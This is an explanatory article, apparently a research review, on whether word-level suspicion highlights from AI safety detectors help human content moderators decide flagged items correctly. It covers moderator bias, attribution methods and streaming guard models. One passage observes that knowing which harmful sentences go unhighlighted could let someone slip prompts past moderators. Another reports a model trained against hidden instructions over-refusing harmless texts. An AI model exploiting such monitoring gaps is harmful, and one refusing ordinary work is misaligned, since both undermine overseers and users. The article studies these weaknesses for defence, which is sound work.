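# Do token-level suspicion highlights help human moderators decide correctly?

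## Flagged content, highlighted words and what counts as deciding correctly

Content moderation means checking content against a company's rules and acting on whatever breaks them. Social networks have done it for years, and companies that run chatbots now do it too, for both users' prompts and the AI system's answers. There is too much text for people to read it all, so an automatic detector scores it first and flags the items that seem to need review. A human moderator then decides on some of those flags.

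Some detectors can also score each token, the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of one. A review tool can colour the text by score, so that the moderator sees at once which words triggered the flag. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) argues that language models, though unreliable in their final verdicts, are good at picking out the problematic parts of a text, and could save moderators some of the work of matching content to complicated rules. The highlights may not help moderators decide correctly more often, however, because they come from the same detector that may have flagged the item by mistake.

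### From detector to decision

Suppose a user types this into a chatbot: "In my novel the tenant poisons her landlord. Which garden plant would a coroner overlook?" A detector for violent content gives the prompt 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company flags everything above 0.80. (The prompt and the numbers are invented.)

Many flags never reach a person. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the usual response to a problematic prompt is a warning or a block. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for possible violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then assess the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case on for closer review, or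 dismiss it. If the violation is serious enough, the user loses the account but can appeal. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes an OpenAI post that describes the reviewers as a small team, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. Smaller companies may run their own review queues, since Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* recommends internal human review of flagged prompts to businesses that build on its model Claude.

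In its account, OpenAI does not mention whether its reviewers see highlighted words, so both versions of the screen described here are hypothetical. Without highlights, the moderator sees the prompt about the landlord in plain black text, the earlier messages, the label "violence" and perhaps the score. With highlights, the screen is the same except that "poisons", "coroner" and "overlook" are red. The highlights add no facts about the user, but they change where the moderator looks first, and the words that make an innocent reading likely, "In my novel", are not highlighted. To check them, the moderator has to scroll up and see whether the user has been writing a novel.

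### Three kinds of highlight

The red words in that prompt are suspicion highlights, which mark the words that a detector scores as pointing to a violation. One way to choose them is with an attribution method, which assigns each word a share of responsibility for the detector's score. However, much of the research on coloured text is about people checking AI-written answers, where the colours mean something else.

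An uncertainty highlight marks words that a language model generated with low probability. If a chatbot answers that a bridge opened in 1931 and the model gave "1931" a low probability, the reader sees the date highlighted and may look it up. The highlight is a weak hint, because a model also gives a low probability to a good word when several synonyms would have done as well, and it can produce a false statement with high probability.

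A support highlight marks words in an answer that are said to rest on facts in the question or in a source document. Colour is reassuring in this case, so the uncoloured words deserve a second look. A reader who mistook support highlights for suspicion highlights, or the reverse, would check the wrong words.

The decisions also differ. Someone looking at uncertainty or support highlights decides whether to believe a text, while a moderator using suspicion highlights decides whether to act against the person who wrote it. Experiments with the first two kinds can show whether people can use imperfect highlights to catch mistakes, but they are weaker evidence on whether a moderator will uphold a flag that should have been dismissed.

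### Scoring a moderator's decisions

In an invented queue of 100 flagged prompts, 80 are violations and 20 are false flags, harmless prompts that the detector flagged by mistake. Without highlights, a moderator upholds 72 of the violations and 10 of the false flags. With highlights, the same moderator upholds 76 and 14. In the table, H is the share of true violations upheld and F is the share of false flags upheld.

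| Measure | How to compute it | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all items | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement | decisions that match the detector ÷ all items | 82% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | false flags upheld ÷ all false flags (F) | 50% | 70% |
| Under-reliance | violations dismissed ÷ all violations (1 − H) | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity, d' | z(H) − z(F) | 1.28 | 1.12 |
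| Response bias, c | −½[z(H) + z(F)] | −0.64 | −1.08 |

Accuracy is the obvious measure, and here it does not change, because the moderator catches four more violations but also wrongly upholds four more harmless prompts. Agreement rises by eight points because, in a queue that holds only flagged items, it is just the share of flags upheld. A company might easily mistake this rise for progress, but a moderator who upheld every flag without reading the prompts would score 100% on agreement and 80% on accuracy, only two points below the accuracy of the moderator who reads them.

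People often over-rely on a machine, accepting its verdict when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting its verdict when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on matters from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When people's first judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. So people in these studies erred more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice.

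Those figures depend on having a first judgement to compare with. A moderator who opens a flagged item usually has none, and some of the ten false flags upheld without highlights may be on prompts that this moderator would have judged harmful without a detector. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the 50% reflects automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other available evidence. The increase from 50% to 70% is more informative, because the flag was present both times and only the highlighting changed.

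Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person tells violations from harmless items (sensitivity) and how readily the person upholds flags (response bias). *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the simplest version, the equal-variance Gaussian model, to people who work with an automatic classifier. In this model, each item gives the moderator an impression of how bad it looks. These impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless items and one for violations, which look worse on average. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The moderator upholds the flag on any item that looks worse than some cut-off. Response bias, c, is the position of that cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means the moderator leans towards upholding flags.

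The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28. Without highlights, H is 0.90 and F is 0.50, so

d' = 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 and c = −½(1.28 + 0) = −0.64.

With highlights, H is 0.95 and F is 0.70, so

d' = 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 and c = −½(1.64 + 0.52) = −1.08.

The moderator has become slightly worse at telling the two kinds of item apart and much more willing to uphold. If someone upholds all 80 violations, z(H) is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for people who check AI-written statements, adds half a hit to the hit count and one to the total, so H becomes 80.5/81. In practice, 100 items from one moderator would be too few to support a conclusion, because the standard error of each d' here is between 0.3 and 0.4, which is more than the difference between them.

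A leaning towards upholding is not a fault in itself. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains why a person with a detector's help should use two cut-offs, a more lenient one for items that the system flagged and a stricter one for the rest. How lenient depends on the mix of items and on the stakes. The formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, put into moderation terms, is

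β* = (false flags ÷ violations) × (stakes of a harmless item ÷ stakes of a violation),

where the stakes are the value of deciding an item rightly plus the cost of deciding it wrongly. β* is the point at which upholding starts to pay: how many times likelier the moderator's impression must be under "violation" than under "false flag". With equal stakes it is 20/80, or 0.25. In the Gaussian model the best c equals the natural logarithm of β* divided by d', which for the moderator without highlights comes to −1.08.

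That moderator's c was −0.64, stricter than ideal. Leaning further without losing sensitivity would have raised accuracy to about 83%. The highlights moved c to −1.08 but also reduced sensitivity somewhat, and the two effects cancelled out. If judging a harmless item correctly mattered four times as much, say because a wrongful ban cuts someone off from their work, β* would be 1 and the moderator should not lean at all.

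Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a similar effect in real people. They gave 290 adults in Britain puzzles of 16 words each and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups. But compared with the unaided group, c was 0.19 lower when the AI gave only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower when it added an explanation and cues about its uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation stayed close to the unaided group.

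"Hidden bias" is perhaps too strong a name for that. The baseline c was very strict, at 1.16, so even after the largest shift people were still reluctant to say that a theme was there, and a less strict cut-off may have suited the task. Word puzzles are also very different from threats and poisonings, and none of the participants was working through a queue of flags. The experiment is a good reason to report d' and c separately, but it gives no estimate of the effect of suspicion highlights.

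### What the queue leaves out

All of these measures start from items the detector flagged. Violations the detector missed never enter the queue, so highlights cannot help with them.

To find out how many hateful posts a detector misses, someone has to read unflagged material. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets drawn from a single day in September 2022, regardless of their detector scores. About 0.29% were hateful. Roughly half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of detector scores, so a team that read only those top-scoring tweets would never see the other half. If highlights raised H from 0.90 to 0.95, as in the example, that team would catch 47.5% of all hateful tweets instead of 45%.

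The same figures suggest that the base rate, the share of items in the queue that really are violations, would be around 4.5% in that top slice, compared with 80% in the example. Highlights in the example gain five points on violations and lose twenty on false flags, so accuracy ties only because violations are exactly four times as common as false flags. If 50 of 100 items were violations, highlights would lower accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. At 4.5%, they would lower it from 52% to 33%. Real moderators would presumably turn stricter in a queue so full of harmless posts, so the exact numbers would differ. Still, accuracy in one queue is a poor guide to accuracy in another with a different base rate.

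Those scores came mostly from older detectors. Tonneau and colleagues tried GPT-5.1, a newer general-purpose model, but the problem remained because it found most of the hate only by also flagging a lot of harmless content.

Chatbot companies also miss things. After the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the attacker had held a second ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). Although OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

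### Who decides what is correct

The attacker's first account is a harder case, because the detector did flag it. In June 2025, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police. About a dozen employees debated the case, according to The Standard, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some saw signs of real-world violence and wanted to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had since revised its criteria and would refer the same account under the new ones.

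OpenAI considered the original decision correct under the June 2025 policy, but it was wrong under the February 2026 policy, on the same evidence. A study that scores moderators against a written policy therefore has to score them against a single version. Even then, people who know the policy well can read a conversation differently.

Expert panels and majority votes have the same weakness. Three annotators labelled each tweet for Tonneau and colleagues, but they agreed only moderately on where to draw the line between hateful and merely offensive. A label decided by a two-to-one vote looks as certain as a unanimous one.

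Appeals are no better as a standard. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The reversals amount to about 11% of appeals and about 0.4% of bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because most banned users never appealed, the bans cover all kinds of violations, and a violation that a moderator wrongly allows leads to no ban that could be appealed.

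A few disputed labels can reverse a result. In the 100-prompt example, the 14 false flags upheld with highlights might include the 10 upheld without them. If a second panel then ruled that the other four were violations, the queue would hold 84 violations and 16 false flags. Accuracy would be 78% without highlights and 86% with them, and d' would be 0.75 and 1.35 respectively. Highlights that seemed to do slight harm would now seem to help a lot, even though the moderator's decisions hadn't changed. The panel should therefore judge the prompts without seeing the highlights.

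## Why a highlight might help a moderator or mislead one

A detector computes its highlights from the flagged item's text, which the moderator can also read. Someone who read every word of the landlord prompt with full attention would learn nothing about the prompt from the red on "poisons". But moderators skim, tire and work against the clock, so highlights can help them and, for the same reasons, can easily mislead them.

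### What colour can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove the point about the tireless reader. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how texts, scores and highlights relate to the truth and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. If R is that person's average payoff, then

R(text, score, highlights) = R(text, score).

Highlights cannot change R. They can't lower it, because an ideal reader can ignore them, and they can't raise it, because an ideal reader could work them out from the text and the score. By the same reasoning, the score does not help an ideal reader who has everything the detector read. It becomes useful if the detector also used information the moderator can't see, such as the account's earlier bans.

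Any benefit from highlights must therefore come from real readers' shortcomings. Guo and colleagues describe one: a person may take in only part of the text, as when a moderator skims a long prompt at the end of a shift. Someone who takes it all in may still choose badly under time pressure, and highlights might then help them estimate whether the detector got this item right. But a newcomer who knows neither the subject nor the detector has no basis for judging the score or the highlights.

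Highlights most obviously help people search. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance Using Complex Visual Displays*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues had people look for items on realistic Space Shuttle screens that highlighted the right item, a wrong one, or nothing. Correct highlighting helped on the badly laid-out screens. Unlike a moderator, though, these people knew there was something to find. The amount of highlighting also matters. *DxHF* (2025) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people read better when fewer words were highlighted.

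Faster search would be valuable even if accuracy stayed the same. Tonneau and colleagues simulated review teams as large as those platforms report and found them too small to reduce people's exposure to hate speech by much. Moderators could spend any time that highlights save on items nobody would otherwise read.

Highlights can also expose a bad detector. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.87 to the question "How do I kill a child process in Linux?", which is about stopping a program that another program started. The score alone doesn't show the moderator what went wrong, but red highlights on "kill" and "child" make the mistake obvious.

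This is consistent with the proof because the new information is about the detector, and the ideal reader already knew how the detector behaves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes the idea precise. Many different models could give the same text the same score. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one of them, and informative only if it narrows down how the model could behave. Red highlights on "kill" and "child" would be informative if they ruled out detectors that take the word "Linux" into account.

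Highlights have more room to help when people do poorly without them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, which people judge poorly unaided. Highlighting the words that mattered most to a model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so most of the gain may have had little to do with which words were highlighted. In a second experiment, on whether product reviews were positive or negative, no type of explanation raised accuracy by more than about one point, because participants could already see what the explanations showed. A moderator reading a one-line insult can probably also see the offending words without highlights.

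### Attention, complacency and colour as proof

Highlighting some words draws attention away from others, such as "In my novel" in the landlord prompt. A moderator who starts with the red words has half formed a judgement before reading the innocent context, and may never read it. The score and the highlights come from the same calculation, but a moderator may take the highlights as separate evidence that the detector has found something in those words, and so count the same evidence twice.

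Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, bring together two bodies of research on why people check machines too little. Complacency means poor monitoring of an automatic system, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (commission errors) or fail to act because the machine did not alert them (omission errors). Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to where people direct their attention, and report both in experts as well as novices.

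A moderator with highlights could make either error on a single screen. Upholding the flag on the Linux question would be an error of commission. If the moderator treated the uncoloured text as cleared and missed a real threat three paragraphs below the red words, that would be an error of omission, even though the detector had flagged the item.

Detectors that are usually right make this worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people who oversee automated factories and aircraft will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. She cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A moderation queue is busier, but the rare event in it is a false flag. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged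 83.7% of moderated posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. Bluesky's moderation combines people and AI, so the share among raw flags may be different. If it were the same, a moderator would see about five good flags for every bad one, and agreeing would quickly become a habit.

Bainbridge argues that automation removes the easy parts of a job and can make the hard parts harder, because people lose practice. If moderators only ever read the red words, they may get worse at the slow reading that difficult cases need. Bainbridge also describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work. A moderator who reads the whole prompt and also wonders why "overlook" is red could lose time in the same way.

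She warns that too many flashing red lights confuse an operator, and argues that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and criteria they can follow. Highlights only partly meet this standard, because they show which words raised the score but not which rule those words supposedly broke.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of going along with the machine, often without being aware of it, so overreliance isn't simply laziness. In an invented example, wrongly upholding a flag bothers a moderator as much as five minutes of extra work. If 20% of flags are false, a check that always exposes a false flag is worth one minute of effort. With a better detector, where only 5% are false, it is worth 15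 seconds. Highlights that shorten the check from two minutes to 30 seconds would therefore make checking worthwhile with the worse detector but not with the better one.

### When a highlight makes checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. Its main example is a maze. A person who is told only that there is a way through has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes far less effort than solving the maze. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

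Highlighted text is sometimes enough to verify an AI's answer. If the question is where Einstein was born and the highlight falls on "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the reader needs nothing else. But accurate, convincing highlights can also accompany a wrong verdict. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also highlight a bad reason for a correct verdict, and a person may then reject the verdict or have to solve the problem from scratch.

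To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI help did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld considered the explanation verifiable. In 21 of the other 24 cases they did not, and in the remaining three they did better even without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after the results were out, so it is not an independent test. Their standard is also higher than a company needs, because highlights that made moderators better than unaided moderators would be useful even if the detector alone did better than both. However, Fok and Weld put highlights on toxic comments in the group that does not allow verification, which is a bad sign for moderation.

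Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the role of effort directly. They asked 340 online participants which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of the participants also saw the AI's path. In small and medium mazes, seeing the path did not change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced this over-reliance. In later experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to follow, and people over-relied less when a correct answer paid more.

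The result suggests that highlights should help most with long, tiring items. But whenever this AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so participants could see the mistake where they were already looking. Detectors make similarly visible mistakes on questions about Linux, but many of their other mistakes have no such visible sign.

Guo and colleagues think verifiability is too narrow a test, because an explanation that proves nothing can still help if it tends to look different when the machine is wrong. For example, a moderator who has noticed that flags with a single red word are usually false could use that pattern as a clue. But moderators can learn such a pattern only if they later find out which decisions were right.

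### Three flagged items

The three items below are invented, and the policy in force bans slurs, threats and instructions for making weapons but allows news reporting.

Suppose a user shares one sentence from a news report, in which a court hears that a shop owner shouted a slur at a family. The detector flags the post and highlights the slur in red. The quotation marks and the words "the court heard" are right beside it, so a moderator who looks at the highlighted word can see within seconds that the detector reacted to the word and not to how the user was using it. The highlight helps here by exposing the detector's mistake, since the post is too short for it to save much searching. However, a hurried moderator who takes the highlight as proof will uphold the flag.

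The next post is a message to a stranger: "Your daughter walks home past the canal at four. It gets dark so early now." It contains no violent word. A good detector may flag it anyway, but an attribution method then has to divide the score among ordinary words, and perhaps "daughter", "canal" and "dark" turn red. The threat comes from the combination of these words and from the sender knowing the girl's route when they shouldn't. A moderator who checks the red words one by one may conclude that the detector made a mistake and dismiss a correct flag. Showing the message without highlights, or colouring all of it, might work better here.

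The last item is a prompt of 3,000 words. Nearly all of it is lecture notes on industrial chemistry that the user wants tidied up, but one sentence halfway down asks how to make a poisonous gas at home. Reading the whole prompt takes more than ten minutes. If the red highlight is on that sentence, the moderator can find it and judge it in seconds, much as the maze-solver follows a path. If the highlight is on "toxic" and "chlorine" in the notes, the moderator sees ordinary chemistry and dismisses the flag without reading the request.

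### Why harm outside the marks is harder to catch

Because a prompt breaks the policy if any part of it does, a moderator can prove a violation from a single bad passage but has to read the whole prompt to prove that it is harmless. Fok and Weld point out the same asymmetry in mazes, where a path that crosses a wall does not prove that there is no way out.

A moderator can therefore check whether the marked words justify the flag, which is often enough to catch a mistaken one. In a one-sentence post, this check is enough to decide the case because the moderator can already see the rest of the text. In the long prompt, it shows only that the marked words don't justify the flag. The moderator will miss any harm elsewhere unless they read on, and the highlights don't show where to look. Radiologists have the same worry about lesions that their software leaves unmarked.

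Even so, highlights could raise the total number of violations that a moderator catches. Suppose 100 long prompts each contain one harmful sentence, and a moderator finds 80 of them without highlights. With highlights, the moderator recognises every harmful sentence that is highlighted but reads the rest so quickly that they find only 20% of the others. If the highlights cover 90 of the harmful sentences, the moderator finds 92, but the number found among the ten without highlights drops from eight to two. If the highlights cover only 50, the total falls to 60. The highlights must cover more than 75 to raise the total above 80. A company that looked only at the total might see the improvement to 92 and overlook the eight sentences that were missed. Anyone who learned which harmful sentences the detector doesn't highlight could write prompts that the moderator would probably miss.

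The table lists what each account predicts when highlights are added to a queue of flagged items. Guided attention, complacency and easier checking can all raise accuracy on correct flags, so that measure does little to distinguish the accounts. Accuracy on false flags is a better test, because it should rise if highlights make checking easier and fall if they make moderators complacent.

| Account | Accuracy on correct flags | Accuracy on false flags | Agreement | Time | Harm in unmarked text |
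|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited information (ideal reader) | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Guided attention | Higher in long texts | Lower if the innocent context is far from the marks | Higher | Shorter in long texts | Found less often |
| Complacency and automation bias | Higher, because moderators uphold more flags | Lower | Higher | Shorter | Found less often |
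| Verifiability | Higher if the marked passage is itself a violation; no gain on implied threats | Higher if the mistake is visible at the marks | Higher on correct flags, lower on false ones | Shorter if checking the marks is quicker than reading | No gain |

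## Tests of whether highlights mark the right words

Highlights that miss too many harmful passages can be worse for a moderator than no highlights. The number missed depends on both the detector and the method that turns its score into colours, because two methods can mark different words in the same post.

### How a word gets its score

The simplest method is called leave-one-out. The software hides one word, runs the detector again and records how far the score falls. If s is the score for the whole text and s₋ᵢ is the score with word i hidden, the word's share is

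Δᵢ = s − s₋ᵢ.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) use this formula with their detector, LLaDA-Guard, to find the risky words in prompts. The table applies the formula, with invented scores, to the question "How do I kill a child process in Linux?"

| Hidden word | Score without it | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.87 | – |
| "kill" | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| "child" | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| "process" | 0.91 | −0.04 |
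| "Linux" | 0.89 | −0.02 |

A tool that coloured every word with a Δ above 0.10 would turn "kill" and "child" red. "Process" and "Linux" have negative values, which means they counted slightly in the user's favour. Most displays of suspicion would leave those two words black, though a second colour for negative values could help a moderator notice the innocent reading.

Leave-one-out breaks down when either of two words would be enough to trigger the flag. Suppose a prompt containing "poison" and "arsenic" scores 0.90. It scores 0.87 with only "poison" left, 0.88 with only "arsenic" left, and 0.10 with neither. Hiding one word at a time gives "poison" a share of 0.02 and "arsenic" 0.03, so neither turns red. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, solve this by averaging a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. The share of "poison" is then

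½[(0.87 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.88)] = 0.395,

and "arsenic" gets 0.405. Together they account for the whole difference of 0.80. But the number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so in practice the software estimates the shares from a sample. LIME, another popular method, also uses samples. It hides random sets of words, records the scores, and fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

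Gradient methods instead use the detector's internal calculations to measure how much the score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed very slightly. Integrated gradients, a more thorough version, adds up these changes along a path from a blank text to the real one.

Attention is another internal signal. A language model gives weights to the words it uses at each step, and an attention-based tool marks the words that have the highest weights when the detector produces its verdict. This takes little compute, but Lek and colleagues warn that attention is only indirect evidence, because a word can have a high weight without changing the score.

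Attribution methods often rank the words in a post differently. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compared four methods' rankings on the same posts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and a simple gradient method had the most similar rankings, with a τ of about 0.45. Integrated gradients scored 0.25 to 0.30 against each of those two, and LIME's rankings had almost no agreement with any of the others. A moderator could therefore see different words highlighted on the same post just because the company had changed its attribution method.

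Which words are highlighted also depends on the cut-off. A tool that always colours the five highest-scoring words will colour five words even in a harmless post. A fixed score threshold avoids this, but may leave a flagged post with no colour if the scores are low and evenly spread.

### Detectors that score each token directly

Some newer detectors need no attribution method, because they produce a score at every token as a chatbot writes its answer. The company can then stop a harmful answer partway through. These scores usually don't show which words are suspicious, even though they look like highlights.

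The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the Qwen team made the training labels for the streaming version of its detector. The team took answers already labeled "unsafe" or "controversial" as a whole and looked for the token at which each first became so. To test a token, they cut the answer off there and had several language models write endings. The token passed if another version of Qwen3Guard rated at least 85% of the completed answers unsafe or controversial. Since models sometimes add a harmful ending to a harmless beginning, a larger language model then judged the unfinished text on its own. The first token to pass both tests was the onset, and the team gave that token and every later one the label of the whole answer.

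Suppose an answer has twelve sentences. The fourth gives a dangerous instruction, the ninth advises wearing gloves, and the last offers further help. Under this scheme, the training label is "unsafe" from somewhere in the fourth sentence to the end, including the advice about gloves and the offer of help. If the detector learned its labels well, a screen coloured by its scores would show black text up to that point and red text after it. The moderator would know where to start reading, but not which of the red words were harmful.

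The scores are even less useful as highlights on prompts. The Qwen team trained the detector to score a prompt only at its final token, so it never learned to score the individual words of a prompt like the one about the landlord.

The team also checked the onsets against human judgement. People agree poorly on individual tokens, so annotators marked the first sentence in which an answer became unsafe or controversial. The team dropped the answers on which annotators disagreed. In about 86% of the remaining 813, the first token the detector flagged was in the marked sentence. That is a good result for a marker that means "start reading here", but dropping the disputed answers probably removed many of the hardest ones. On 569 answers that included the model's private reasoning, the detector found the unsafe content within 128 tokens only about 67% of the time.

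In detectors of this kind, the score at each token reflects all the text so far. A tool could instead highlight increases in the score, colouring a word red only if the score jumped when that word appeared. Lek and colleagues measured such running scores by revealing prompts to detectors a little at a time. In one set of prompts, the score jumped at the phrase "credit card details", and moving the phrase could reverse the detector's classification.

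### False alarms from single keywords

That leap is an example of a common fault, in which one alarming word or phrase outweighs everything around it. Lek and colleagues tested detectors on harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard, an open detector, wrongly flagged 23% of them, the largest version of Qwen3Guard flagged 20%, and LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5%, but it did worse on average than the other three on test sets that mixed harmful and harmless texts.

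Other researchers describe the same fault. In *GLiGuard* (2026), the words that triggered false alarms include "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", used figuratively or innocently. However, the paper describes a notable portion of its supposed false alarms as reasonable flags with doubtful labels. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a language model trained to resist hidden instructions refused about 70% of a small set of harmless texts, including software documentation that began "To ignore whitespace differences". That model was not a moderation detector, but a detector with the same fault would send moderators many similar false alarms.

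Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used Shapley values and integrated gradients to look for the words behind such errors. They trained a detector on comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. It made 118 false flags and 120 misses. In the false flags they examined, the attribution was concentrated on an isolated word, often a swear word or a political term. One was a sarcastic comment about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses". In the misses, the attribution was weak and spread out because the hostility was indirect.

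Dhara and Sheth's results can't show how reliably a single red word would tell moderators that a flag is false, although the evidence above seems to support using it as a sign. Their example of a correct flag, a comment that calls someone a moron, also depends on a few strong words, and they chose representative cases without counting how often each pattern occurred.

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to how detectors combine token scores. They study probes, small detectors that read a language model's internal activity, in conversations about chemical and biological weapons. Earlier probes gave most weight to the highest scores, so a few technical terms could get a harmless conversation between experts flagged. The new method averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight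 highest-scoring windows. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes.

The windows overlap, so one extreme token still raises the scores of up to sixteen of them, and eight high-scoring windows may not be eight separate pieces of evidence. The method also works against this by penalising uneven scores on harmless conversations during training. But He and colleagues report that long professional discussions full of technical terms still cause errors.

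Better detectors will probably make fewer mistakes, but highlights may expose a smaller share of them. When a detector overreacts to one word, as in the Linux question, the moderator can easily spot the error because that word is marked red. But when a detector misreads a long conversation between chemists, much of the text may be red, and the moderator would need some chemistry to see what went wrong.

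Some developers have moved from single tokens to longer units. *PGuard* (2026), a detector from Alibaba, scores every token but is trained on labelled segments, because judging safety often requires reading a span of text in context. It can also report a score only once every few tokens, since risks typically appear across phrases or passages.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge a chatbot's answer one sentence at a time in *SentGuard*. They argue that token-level detectors raise frequent false alarms because they act on fragments. Their results only partly support this. On two of the five test sets, the token-level version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged fewer safe answers than SentGuard did (3.8% against 4.6%, and 4.0% against 4.5%). SentGuard's clearer advantage was speed. On the second of those sets, it caught 89% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with 53% for Qwen3Guard.

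Highlighting whole sentences would suit the long chemistry prompt and would avoid marking only scattered words of an implied threat. But in a one-sentence post, the whole text would be highlighted, which would give the moderator no more information than the flag.

### Faithful marks and plausible marks

Highlights can be right in two senses. They are faithful if they mark the words that influenced the detector's output, and plausible if they mark the words that people would mark. A highlight can easily be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful.

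Suppose a user asks: "Ignore the typos. How do I get into my neighbour's flat without her noticing?" The detector gives the prompt a suspicion score of 0.91. It learned to associate "ignore" with attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, so hiding that word lowers the score to 0.30, while hiding "get into my neighbour's flat" lowers it only to 0.85. People mark the eight words from "get" to "noticing" as harmful.

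Highlighting "Ignore" is faithful but looks absurd, and a hurried moderator might dismiss a correct flag because of it. If the tool instead highlights "get into my neighbour's flat", which is plausible, the moderator would rightly uphold the flag but wouldn't see its real cause. The same detector may also flag "Ignore the typos and proofread my essay", and if the tool always highlights the words that look worst, the company may take a long time to find out why.

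Researchers put numbers on both qualities. If E is the set of words the tool marks and R is the set people mark, a common measure of plausibility is

F1 = 2 × |E ∩ R| ÷ (|E| + |R|),

where the bars mean "number of words in". Faithfulness is often measured as the prediction drop, the fall in the detector's score when the marked words are removed. The mark on "Ignore" has an F1 of 0 and a drop of 0.61. The mark on the neighbour's flat has an F1 of 2 × 5 ÷ (5 + 8), or 0.77, and a drop of 0.06.

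Both measures have flaws. Marking more words usually produces a bigger drop, and the remaining text may be so garbled that the detector reacts to the damage. F1 has a worse problem for moderation. People would mark no harmful words in a harmless post, so R is empty and F1 is zero whichever words are highlighted. F1 therefore can't be used to distinguish good highlights from bad ones on false flags, where a moderator most needs to notice that something is wrong.

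*Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* used HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which people had marked the words that justified each label. On these real posts too, the method that people would find most sensible differed from the one that best identified what the detector depended on. Attention matched the human marks best, with an F1 of 0.60. Integrated gradients produced the largest prediction drop, up to 0.74, while LIME produced comparatively small ones.

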